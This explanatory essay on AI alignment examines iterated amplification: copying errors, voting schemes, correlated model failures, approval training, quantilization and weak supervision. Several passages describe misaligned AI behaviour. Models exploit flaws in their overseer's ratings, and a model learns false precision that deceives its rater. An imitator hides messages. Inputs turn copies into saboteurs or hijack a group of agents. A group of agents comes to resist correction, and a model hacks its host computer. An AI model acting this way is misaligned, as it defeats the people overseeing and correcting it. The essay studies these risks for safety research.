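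*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth of errors in plain copying comes partly from the training loss. The older analysis counts disagreements with the expert, while language models usually train on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the expert's choice. With the logarithmic loss, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the imitator uses the same parameters at every step. If the total reward available is also fixed regardless of length, the shortfall doesn't grow at all. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert. A simplified test on language gave broadly similar but less tidy results.

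But the main guarantee assumes that some setting of the imitator's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. That assumption fails for the block-stacking robot and for any X that has run out of capacity. Foster and colleagues write that their results extend to this case, but they leave a thorough study of it to others. They also prove that quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices vary at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. H's choices certainly vary, since she wouldn't word the same transit report identically twice.

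### Copies of copies

A model that learns from an earlier model's answers can lose behaviour that those answers happen to omit. Suppose H warns about an unsafe tunnel in one report out of 1,000, and each generation trains on 2,000 reports by the generation before. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, there is a 13.5% chance that the first set of reports contains no such warning. Once a set contains none, no later model can learn to give one. By the tenth set, the chance that the warnings have disappeared is about 71%. Real models may do better because they can generalize from other kinds of warning, but sampling alone can remove rare behaviour.

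Researchers call the general problem *model collapse*. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that language models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output first lost the rare parts of the original data and eventually wrote nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that year that such experiments discard the old data at every step. When Gerstgrasser's team kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse.

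This reply only partly fits iterated amplification. H′, the model that stands in for H, can always train on H's own decisions, including the old ones, so it never has to be a copy of a copy. But X trains on the group's answers, and the answers from earlier rounds are supposed to be worse than the current ones. A designer who keeps them all to preserve variety also trains X on answers the group has since improved on.

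Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, examined one such second-hand step. To have a known standard of truth, they used a language model with 3 billion parameters as an oracle and treated its answers as correct by definition. They trained a smaller teacher model and a still smaller student model on some of the oracle's answers. They then trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, using 200,000 to 500,000 prompts, depending on the task. Throughout this training, they measured the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle on prompts the student had not seen.

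When the student trained for up to 50 passes over the same fixed set of teacher answers, its distance from the teacher kept falling. Its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, which means the student was by then learning to copy the teacher's errors. Tiapkin and colleagues call this *teacher hacking*. It differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but no longer improves on new ones.

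Teacher hacking did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers for each pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. With a fixed total number of answers, using fewer prompts and more answers to each made it worse. Collecting two or three times as many answers for the same prompts reduced it. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the student's distance from the teacher normally fell along a straight line. It left that line when hacking began, which gave a warning that didn't require the oracle.

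These findings favour Christiano's design, in which H keeps producing new answers while X trains. But they come from small models of an older type and from one step of copying. Even with fresh data, the student still copies the teacher's mistakes.

### Three agents and a vote

Christiano proposes *reliability amplification* to reduce random failures. It combines several agents that each fail rarely into a group that fails even less often. Three copies of X discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. Each copy then marks the answers it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the answers with the most approvals.

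If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, two or more of the three fail together only 0.03% of the time, and nothing protects the group in those cases. Exactly one copy fails about 2.9% of the time, and the result then depends on whether the other two can recognize a good answer. If they always can, the group fails 0.03% of the time. If the group chose among the three proposals at random, it would still fail about 1% of the time. If the copies are better than chance at telling good proposals from bad ones, the failure rate falls between these two figures, and designers could repeat the procedure to lower it further.

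In the best case, voting removes more error than the decomposition adds. H now consults ten groups of three copies, and each group fails 0.03% of the time, so her answer fails 0.3% of the time, compared with 1% for a single copy.

Voting can't remove the failures that distillation adds afterwards, so these set a floor. If each distillation adds 0.1%, the new model's failure rate settles at about 0.103%, however many rounds follow. If each adds more than about 0.85%, there is no such resting point, and the rate climbs round after round. The starting point matters too. With 0.1% added each time, a first model that fails more than about 3.4% of the time gets worse instead of better. (The calculations are not Christiano's, but he does note that the reliability of the person and of the learning procedure limits what voting can achieve.)

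Ordinary computers use the same method, running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. Christiano lists several reasons why it is harder here. One is that a question about transit may have many good answers, while a calculation has one correct result. Suppose 99 answers are good, one is bad, and each copy picks among the 100 at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one, voting can't separate the bad answer from the good ones, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

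The copies also have to be about equally able. If each copy has a 1% chance of being a malicious superintelligence and a 99% chance of being a friendly person, a discussion among three of them offers little protection, because a superintelligence can win the argument. Even a bad copy that can't get its own answer accepted can tip the vote between the other two answers towards the one more likely to cause trouble later.

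Voting is also harder on long tasks, because an agent often acts on a plan that the others can't see. If three copies propose different first moves, each based on its own plan, choosing a move means relying on one copy from then on. If that copy later fails, the others don't know how to continue. The copies therefore have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry out. This discussion also leaves each copy less time for the question itself.

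Reliability amplification thus costs some capability, just as capability amplification costs some reliability. Christiano's condition for the combination to make progress is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

A round of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of voting lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Offsetting the increase in failures from one round of capability amplification takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting, and the condition requires that those voting rounds together lower capability by less than Δ′.

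With ten parts, R′ is about 10. A vote that reduces failures from 1% to 0.03% has an R of about 34, so each capability round needs about two thirds of a voting round. If a capability round gains 3 units of capability, a voting round can lose up to about 4.6. If the copies are so poor at recognizing good answers that voting only halves their failures, each capability round needs 3.3 voting rounds, and a voting round can lose no more than 0.9 units. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the condition would hold. He expected amplification to be a plausible strategy if voting works well, but thought that otherwise cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent from weak ones.

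All of this depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of X's failures affect every copy that receives the same question. Of the 1%, 0.2% are then out of reach of any vote. Three copies fail 0.22% of the time, and a decomposition into ten parts raises that to 2.2%, which is worse than one copy alone. Adding thousands of voters would reduce it only to 2.0%. In general, if shared failures make up more than a tenth of the total, no amount of voting can offset a split into ten parts. (With three parts, as in the transit example, the limit is a third.)

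The table follows the failure rate over four rounds. Each round splits the question into ten parts, and each distillation adds 0.1%.

| Round | No voting | Three voters, independent failures | Three voters, a fifth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 0.40% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.15% | 5.5% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 0.11% | 15% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 0.10% | 54% |

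### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well when its conditions hold. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the best models of the time, working alone, usually failed with more than five or six disks.

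Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received the previous move, the positions of the disks and a rule for choosing the next move. It returned a move and the new positions, which went to the next call. For every move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other.

If a single answer is correct with probability p and there is one rival answer, the chance that the correct one gets k votes ahead first is

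1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each sampled move is correct with probability p = 0.999, the chance of making a million correct moves without voting is effectively zero. With a required lead of three votes, each move goes wrong about once in a billion times, so the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9%. The full run made no errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks don't need many more votes per move.

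Voting on each move was essential. If each call had to produce many moves, correct calls would still match, but each additional move would make a call less likely to be entirely correct. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The puzzle's design nearly guarantees that it meets Christiano's conditions. Each step has exactly one right answer, so the copies don't have to settle on one of several acceptable moves. The positions of the disks contain everything the next call needs, so no call relies on a plan that the others can't see. The copies are equally able, and none is trying to mislead the rest. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they also supplied the method of solving the puzzle, so the experiment tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one.

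In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the models proposed ways to split each problem, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted again on the results. As the number of votes increased, accuracy reached 100% for five-digit numbers and about 95% for six-digit numbers. Having the models work out how to split a problem is closer to what H does, though each multiplication problem still has one right answer.

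Even in the Hanoi run, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Under lenient rules, which tried to repair badly formatted answers, both were wrong on many more. Discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long considerably reduced the number of these shared errors. In very long answers, the model had often made an early mistake and then kept reasoning without making progress.

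One step needed 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top, so it moved disk 13 instead. These answers put disk 13 in different places in the list, which split the wrong votes. The correct answer eventually won, and further samples confirmed that it was the most common. But the researchers found no reason why this step was so much harder than a million others like it, so nobody could have known in advance to take more care over it.

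### How often models fail together

Using different models does not by itself make failures independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random choice would give. In the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

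Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Developers might therefore find it harder to get models that fail independently as their models improve.

Shared errors also weaken checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. If H′ and X come from the same base model, H′ may also approve the errors it shares with X.

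These measurements show how alike the wrong answers are, but not what share of failures all the models have in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) allows a rough estimate. It tested 15 models, and on 1.6% of the questions all of them were wrong. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, so those questions made up about 17% of its failures. That is already over the limit of a tenth, and a vote can fail on many more questions, since the wrong models only need to outvote the rest.

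In practice the majority was right 84.3% of the time, below the best model's 90.5%. Giving weaker models an equal vote may explain part of the difference. But if 15 models were each right only 70% of the time and failed independently, a majority would be right on 95% of questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The pattern extends beyond multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%. The reduction is 53% at a correlation of 0.2 and 67% if the errors are independent.

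Copies of one model should have even more in common than models from different companies. But these tests mostly measured knowledge and judgment. If a model doesn't know a point of Colombian law, none of its copies will either, whereas slips in carrying out a simple instruction may be close to random, as most were in the Hanoi run. Christiano wants voting to prevent failures in which a copy stops cooperating, and nobody has measured which pattern is more typical of those.

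### Questions that lead every copy astray

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that reliability amplification needs the chance of failure to be small on *every* question. If X usually fails on a particular question, voting makes failure more likely. For example, if X gives the same bad answer 60% of the time, that answer wins under the rule from the Hanoi experiment 77% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and 98% of the time with a lead of ten.

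Shah also asked where random failures of cooperation would come from. If the designers make each copy's input so small that the copy always cooperates, voting has no failures to correct. If some inputs do stop a copy from cooperating, they would presumably affect every copy. He suspected that perfect worst-case training would also make voting unnecessary. A partial answer is that language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so imperfect training can leave a small chance of a bad answer on inputs that usually cause no trouble. Voting can correct these occasional errors, but it doesn't help with inputs that usually produce bad answers.

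Christiano treats those inputs as a separate problem. He defines an *attack* as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that persuades a copy of H to sabotage the group. If ten copies read the argument, all ten would become saboteurs. *Security amplification* means combining agents that share such weaknesses into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. It is meant to work by splitting a large question so finely that no agent ever reads anything complex enough to contain an attack.

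To make this precise, Christiano needs a measure of complexity. He imagines asking a well-meaning person to think up a query at random. The person might string letters together or ask about an event in his own life. Half the time, he thinks up some other query and picks one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, its complexity is

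k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a query that comes up once in a million attempts has a complexity of about 20 bits.

Splitting a query can produce simpler subquestions because many different queries lead to the same subquestion. Suppose every query has 16 subquestions. The person uses the subquestion strategy half the time and picks each subquestion one time in 16, so each parent query adds 1/32 of its probability to the subquestion's. If more than 32 equally likely parents lead to the same subquestion, it is more probable than any of them and therefore simpler. For example, "What does a kilometre of tunnel cost?" could arise from hundreds of transit proposals. A subquestion that repeats the whole proposal has only one likely parent, so this argument doesn't show that it is simpler.

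Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity kᴬ, and queries can be divided until they reach some lower complexity k⁰. A group could then break any query that might contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. Building groups out of groups would increase the required complexity further, until no attack was simple enough for anyone to find. However, the group would lose skills that don't work when queries are split, such as translation.

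Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity, though he expected a better one existed. He thought the claim about simple queries was testable. A person who produces one query every 30 seconds could try about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people could try 2 million. By deliberately looking for attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random search. A modest project could therefore check the equivalent of 100 million random queries, or about 27 bits. He felt fairly safe relying on a careful, well-briefed person to withstand that many, but felt unsafe at 10³⁰, or about 100 bits, and didn't know at what point in between the attacks would begin.

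Testing the person can't reveal the flaws that an imperfect imitation adds. H might withstand every simple query while H′ fails on some of them because of the squiggles that Yudkowsky expected to survive training. The safe limit has to hold for H′, so the designers would have to repeat the search on each new model.

In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. *Prize for probable problems* lists Eric Langlois's entry among the winners. Langlois argued that a group can be vulnerable even if no member is. Agents who pass messages and follow simple rules can, in principle, run any computer program, so an attacker might write an input that makes the group run a program of the attacker's choice, even though each agent sees only a harmless fragment. Langlois compared this with return-oriented programming, in which a hacker who can't add code to a program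 strings together pieces of the code already there. He suspected that any group flexible enough to answer general questions would be vulnerable to such attacks.

William Saunders added that this defence, which protects each agent by showing it less, might make such attacks harder for the group to notice. Someone who reads a whole document may see that it contains a disguised program, but a group whose members each read one line may not.

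Christiano raised a related danger that can arise without an attacker. One agent asks what the user wants, and another asks which action would best satisfy those wants. Each question is reasonable, but together they turn the group into a system that maximizes an estimate of someone's values, and such a system may not accept correction. He concluded that good sense would not be enough to prevent this, and that H would have to understand which kinds of optimization make a group stop cooperating. He hoped researchers would work this out, and considered it an important open theoretical question.

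## Training on approval instead of, or together with, imitation

Designers bring optimization into the scheme more directly when they reward X for answers the overseer rates highly instead of for resembling the demonstrator. In the block-stacking case, suppose the overseer gives 1 to a standing pile and 0 to a collapsed one. If only the slow stacks stand, a robot that stacks slowly in a share r of its trials gets an average rating of r, so it does best by stacking slowly every time. Christiano's fallback on Arbital, which is to maximize good outcomes or a rater's score, can therefore give slow stacking the highest rating even though the person never demonstrates it.

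Approval-based amplification uses such ratings in the distillation step. X writes two answers to a question, and H decides which is better, asking copies of X subquestions to help her judge. *Reinforcement learning* then makes highly rated answers more likely. Christiano suggested comparisons because absolute ratings are noisy. If H's marks out of 100 are typically off by 5, she may give the higher mark to the worse of two transit reports that differ in one cost estimate, but she can easily see the difference when she reads them side by side.

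Ratings can also reward an honest partial answer, which ordinary imitation penalized if the group always gave a definite verdict. Suppose H gives 1 for the right verdict, 0 for the wrong one, and 0.6 for an accurate report that the choice depends on unknown maintenance costs. A pure guess between two designs earns 0.5 on average, so X does better to give the partial answer unless it is more than 60% sure of a verdict. If H gave only 0.4 for the partial answer, X would again do better to guess.

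### When a 1% failure rate is harmless

Christiano pointed out that training on approval has some built-in protection against random failures. If an overseer fails 1% of the time, her failures change the average rating of any answer by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. A disastrous answer that deserves 0 therefore averages at most 0.01, and an excellent one that deserves 1 averages at least 0.99. A model that maximizes its average rating still gives the excellent answer every time, whereas a perfect imitator of the same overseer would fail 1% of the time.

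The difference grows over several rounds. With ten copies in each group, exact imitation raised the failure rate from 1% to 9.6% and then to 63%. If the group that fails 9.6% of the time rates answers instead, the disastrous one averages at most 0.096 and the excellent one at least 0.904. The new model still chooses the excellent answer, so it doesn't inherit the group's failures. In this simple case the ratings point the right way until the overseer fails half the time. (Only the figure of 0.01 is Christiano's.)

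This protection doesn't cover answers that deserve ratings less than about 0.01 apart, which can still be ranked in the wrong order. Even a serious danger may make a difference that small. For example, a 1 in 200 chance of recommending an unsafe tunnel lowers a report's average rating by only 0.005 if the worst possible mark is 0. Christiano also noted that a learner may not maximize its rating precisely. A learner that doesn't will sometimes choose badly even when the ratings are right, and amplification can multiply those failures as before.

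The argument fails completely if the overseer's mistakes depend on what she is rating. Suppose a particular 1% of bad answers fool her every time. She still misjudges a random bad answer only 1% of the time, but she always gives the answers in that group full marks. A learner that tries 500 bad answers at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one from the group, and training then makes it more common. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem with faulty sensors in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. A learner may come to prefer situations where an error shows it the maximum reward even though the true reward is small. They found that traditional methods do poorly in such settings, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

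Wei Dai raised this danger in a comment on William Saunders's post *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), asking whether long training would eventually sample an answer that exploits a flaw in the overseer, then make that answer more likely. Saunders agreed, and thought the problem also affected imitative amplification. He hoped the overseer could put more effort into each evaluation as the number of sampled answers grew, or could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He said that both ideas still had to be made to work.

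In another exchange, Wei Dai explained why reading the model's thoughts might not help. Suppose H tends to trust reports that give costs to the nearest cent. Training then rewards false precision, and X learns to write such reports without considering how to deceive her, so an overseer who looks for a plan to deceive her will find none. Hubinger called this a real concern and suggested that the overseer inspect a series of saved versions of the model and retrain from just before the fault appeared, but this works only if she can recognize the fault when she sees it.

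### Hubinger's case for imitation

Hubinger prefers imitative amplification because he can say what it would produce if training succeeded perfectly, which is HCH. He calls a training objective *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that scores perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want. He writes in his overview that the designers control what the people in HCH do, so the designers should be able to ensure that all the optimization comes from those people. Training on approval gives no such assurance, because the models that score perfectly on it include ones that maximize ratings.

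He accepts that no practical training reaches a perfect score. He still cares about the ideal because stronger systems fit their training objective more closely, and an objective with a safe ideal is less likely to turn harmful as systems get stronger. He also grants that a model can go wrong before it reaches that ideal. This concession matters a great deal for imperfect imitators, because none of them has reached it.

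One could try to get both advantages by having H write her own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer is to it. Hubinger doubted that this would stop a model from gaming the ratings, because reading the model's answer could change how H thinks about the rating.

Saunders argued that the two forms of amplification have much the same ideal. If the people in HCH may do anything they like, one of them can consider every possible answer to a question, ask the group how good each one is, and return the one rated highest. An exact imitator would return the same answer. He wrote that with unlimited computing power and perfect distillation, both methods would converge on the answer that the amplified overseer rates highest.

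Rohin Shah and Wei Dai objected that this wasn't what they meant by imitation. If H, for safety, considers only ten transit designs and picks the best, a good imitator should reproduce her limited search, even though an eleventh might score higher. Saunders replied that imitation permits the unlimited search by default, so somebody has to tell H not to do it. Nobody yet knew what a "safe limited search" would be.

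In a later discussion with Hubinger, he argued more generally that without further restrictions, imitative amplification is in the same class as approval-based amplification. Hubinger's restriction was to tell the people in HCH not to run arbitrary computer programs by hand. Saunders thought they would also need to be told not to search all possible texts for the one that earns the most approval. He expected that writing such rules while keeping the system highly capable could take significant further research. Designers could also restrict approval-based amplification, for example by letting a model answer only with direct quotations from a text that people wrote. If both methods need restrictions, the choice between them depends partly on which restrictions reduce the system's ability less.

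Wei Dai thought it meaningless to call HCH aligned without saying how capable it has to be, because HCH would be trivially safe if its members were instructed to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger agreed and restated his claim. He thinks that if designers give real people careful instructions, the resulting HCH is more likely to be too weak to compete than to be misaligned. Another participant was less confident, because human society also consists only of people and often does things that no single intelligent person would choose.

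Another objection applies to both imitation and approval. For any model with a perfect score, there is another that gives the same answers but hacks the computer it runs on first. An objective that depends only on the answers gives both models the same score, so strictly speaking it is never outer aligned at optimum. Yudkowsky illustrates this problem with a cube solver that sends phone signals, and it is why researchers on both sides want overseers to be able to inspect the model itself.

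The positions moved closer together. Saunders thought imitation was more likely to be safe by default for any problem that a group can solve without a search for approval, and he wanted to use imitation as much as possible. But he worried that many problems can't be solved that way. For example, he didn't know how a group that only imitates could find better ways of splitting up questions than people already use.

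### Why some researchers moved towards approval

By 2020, Christiano and the research organisation Ought had both moved away from imitative amplification. Christiano's main reason was that the amplified system eventually exceeds what the model can copy, which was also the basis of his argument against mimicry. Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could instead simplify her answers, as a teacher does for a child, gradually making them harder and simplifying them again when the model stops learning. This resembles meeting halfway, and would similarly lose some of the group's ability.

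Christiano also pointed out that a language model that imitates an expert word by word has to predict how the expert would continue every partial answer, which can be harder than producing a whole answer. H's product of two primes is an example, and a model trained on approval avoids the difficulty by choosing its own primes.

Ought's change came with its move from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of work. Shah explained that distillation can copy a group's answers when the group divides up a task, but has to use the group's evaluation as a reward when the group divides up an evaluation. Saunders also gave a practical reason. Experiments on evaluation are easier to run with people because the trees of questions are smaller and an expert who knows the whole subject can take part. This makes approval easier to study, but not necessarily safer.

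Avoiding reinforcement learning would be worth some loss of ability if it avoided the hardest safety problems, but Christiano doubted that it would. Designers need informed oversight to catch hidden aims whether a model is trained by imitation or reinforcement. He also thought that searching for the highest-rated action is so useful that a competitive system must be able to do it safely in use, however it was trained. Wei Dai thought it still mattered whether an overseer or the training process did the searching. An overseer can decide case by case how many plans to consider and which to avoid, while a training process applies the same rule everywhere, and its designers must fix that rule in advance.

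Approval also limits X to what the overseer can recognize as good. If X finds a maintenance schedule that works for reasons H can't follow, she may rate it poorly. If she rates it well because the results look good, she also rewards schedules that only make the results look good. Her time is also limited. When a rating takes ten times as much computation as an answer, the overseer has to rate fewer than one answer in ten to keep rating from using more computation than answering, so X has to learn from few ratings.

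### Combining the two signals

Many researchers therefore combine the methods. Saunders noted that imitation can speed up learning when a person's demonstrations are good, because the model doesn't have to find good answers by chance. Ratings help more when the demonstrations are poor or hard to reproduce. So designers usually train by imitation first and by reward afterwards. The order matters for the robot because it learns nothing from a reward for standing piles until it happens to stack one. If imitation has taught it to drop the blocks in every trial, it never gets that reward.

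Hubinger proposed the opposite order, in which the reward fades out. Two copies of the amplified system debate a question, and X learns both from winning debates and from imitating the group's answers. The designers gradually reduce the weight of the debates to zero, so that training ends as pure imitation. In another scheme from his overview, the designers train the model both to imitate the group and to lower the chance of catastrophe, as estimated by the group. Hubinger argues that adding the second objective doesn't change the ideal outcome if a model can imitate HCH in a way the group can see is not catastrophic. A model too weak to imitate HCH would have to trade one objective against the other.

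The common way to keep a reward-trained model close to an imitation is to penalize the KL divergence between them. Let b(a) be the probability that the imitation gives answer a, and r(a) the overseer's rating of it. The designers choose a number β for the strength of the penalty, and the new model π maximizes its average rating minus β × KL(π‖b). The best possible π is

π(a) = b(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

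where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its place in the imitation's distribution but gains or loses weight according to its rating.

Suppose imitation has left the robot with one slow stack for every 50 collapses, the same proportion as in the earlier example where the person occasionally stacked slowly herself. With ratings of 1 for a stack and 0 for a collapse, the robot then stacks slowly in 5% of trials at β = 1, 75% at β = 0.2 and 99.8% at β = 0.1, so a weak penalty almost eliminates the collapses. But a penalty of β = 0.1 also lets the probability of an answer grow by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the imitation gives a deceptive answer once in a million attempts, and that answer is rated 1 while all others are rated 0, it now appears about 2% of the time. If the other answers are rated 0.9, the deceptive one becomes only 2.7 times as common. The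 penalty therefore gives the least protection where the imitation is poor, which is where an imperfect imitator most needs help.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor's *quantilization* (2016) limits the search in a different way. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by a score that may be faulty. It keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, then picks one at random, weighted by the base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of what the person might have done. As *When to use quantilization* explains, q = 1 is ordinary imitation. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer.

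The safety guarantee follows from how little any probability can grow. Let b(a) now be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An action outside the top fraction has Q(a) = 0, and one inside it has Q(a) = b(a)/q, so Q(a) is never more than b(a)/q. Let h(a) be the hidden harm that action a does, which is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ b(a)h(a)/q.

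The sum on the left is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the one on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution divided by q. If a planner's ordinary recommendations cause $1 million of hidden damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $10 million on average, however inaccurate the score is. A maximizer has no such limit, because it may always choose the most damaging recommendation.

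*Explained simply quantilizers* describes choosing q as deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for ability. Whether the trade is worth making depends on what the score leaves out. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilization does best when actions can be far worse than their scores suggest but not much better. If losses are limited and unforeseen benefits are not, one might as well maximize. A system that acts freely in the world can probably have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad. One critic observed that a quantilizer can do roughly as well as a perfect optimizer that has to specify its plan in log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 20 bits when q is one in a million. He considered this restriction not much better than other ways of limiting an AI system's output.

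Christiano suggested a KL constraint as a way to do something like quantilizing, but it gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only the average drift from the base model. A model can raise the probability of an action from one in a million to 10% with a KL divergence of only about 1.06 nats from the base. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a q of about 0.35, and it can't raise that action's probability above about three in a million.

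Both guarantees are relative to the base distribution, which in practice would be an imitation of the person. Suppose the person never writes a harmful kind of report, but her imitator does so in 0.1% of cases, and the overseer mistakenly rates these reports highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then picks one 1% of the time, and with q = 0.01 it picks one 10% of the time. At q = 0.001 it always picks one. The bound holds in every case, but it limits harm only relative to the harm done by the imitator, which may be unknown. The bound is useful only if q is much larger than the imitator's probability of producing a harmful output that the overseer rates highly. Yudkowsky's dishonest imitator needed to move only a millionth of its probability, so the bound would limit the risk in a single choice but not across the quadrillion messages he imagined.

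Inexact imitation can also help. A quantilizer based on a person who never stacks slowly will never do so either, but one based on the robot, which succeeds by stacking slowly once for every 50 collapses, will stack slowly in every trial if q = 1/51. The robot's deviations from the person include both the useful slow stack and any hidden message, and only the overseer's rating distinguishes between them.

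Repeating the procedure weakens the bound. If each new model learns to copy a quantilizer built on the previous one, with q = 0.1 each time, then after three rounds an answer can be up to 1,000 times as common as it was in the first imitation, not counting any increase from amplification and inexact copying. Wei Dai, who had suggested quantilization as a remedy for flaws in the overseer, also asked how conservative designers would have to be and how much ability the system would lose as a result. A larger q in each round weakens the bound more slowly but makes the system less likely to choose the best plans.

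### When the overseer is weaker than the model

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested imitation and approval with unreliable overseers in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. Small language models supervised larger ones on tasks with known answers or a trusted judge. A 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one on school mathematics and safe instruction-following, and a 70-billion-parameter one on database queries. The 7-billion-parameter model also supervised the 70-billion-parameter one on mathematics. In each setting, the small model wrote the demonstrations, and a version of it with extra training chose between pairs of answers.

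Imitation worked fairly well despite the poor supervision. The larger model outperformed its supervisor in all four settings, though it still copied some mistakes and did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations. The researchers then trained it further on the small model's choices, using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without training a separate model of the ratings. This improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. The weak overseer was the cause, because DPO did improve the model when the researchers replaced the small model's choices with perfectly accurate ones.

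The strength of the KL penalty, β, explains much of this. With accurate choices, a smaller β consistently worked better, because the model needed to move far from its flawed imitation. With unreliable choices, a small β led the model to exploit the overseer's mistakes, and only a fairly large β gave any improvement. But a large β also kept the model too close to the imitation to unlearn the errors it had copied, because the penalty limits drift towards better answers as well as drift towards answers that merely fool the overseer.

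Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt therefore used the same choices to repair the demonstrations. Their method, *iterative label refinement*, splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a model on each. Each model answers the questions in the half it hasn't seen, and the overseer chooses between its answer and the existing demonstration. If she prefers the new answer, it can replace the old one. Each round replaces at most 15% of the demonstrations. A new model then trains by imitation on the revised set, so it doesn't inherit the previous model's errors directly.

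This method beat DPO in all four settings. The gains were modest, since the charts of results over successive rounds span only about 4 to 8 percentage points. The overseer's choices were unreliable but still essential, because performance fell when the researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations without consulting her.

They write that the demonstrations improve as long as the overseer picks the better answer more than half the time. That holds if the model's answers are about as good as the demonstrations, but it may not hold for a weak imitator. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are correct, 60% of the model's answers are correct, and the overseer picks the right one 60% of the time when only one is right. If errors are independent and she considers every question once, the share of correct demonstrations rises to 64.8%. If only 40% of the model's answers are correct, it falls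 to 55.2%, and she would have to choose correctly more than 69% of the time to prevent a decline. In these experiments the larger model outperformed the demonstrations it learned from. But in iterated amplification the demonstrator is a group more capable than the model, as it was in the toy experiments of 2018, so the overseer may have to be considerably better than chance.

A study with people gave similar results. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained a "random forest" as an unmapped woodland, and another replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. In both rounds, people preferred the model's answer to the human one with at least moderate confidence in more than 20% of comparisons. Repairing the demonstrations again improved the model faster and more steadily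 than DPO did. When DPO's penalty was weak, the model improved quickly and then levelled off.

The people's comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable, since the results most resembled those of the simulations with poor demonstrations and accurate choices. That supports the view that judging is easier than writing, at least for everyday instructions under time pressure. It is weaker evidence about questions that people can't answer even with unlimited time. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt tested only DPO, and other forms of reinforcement learning may work better with a weak overseer. Their workers replaced fewer demonstrations in the second round, either because the model's answers were no longer clearly better or because they had become harder to judge.
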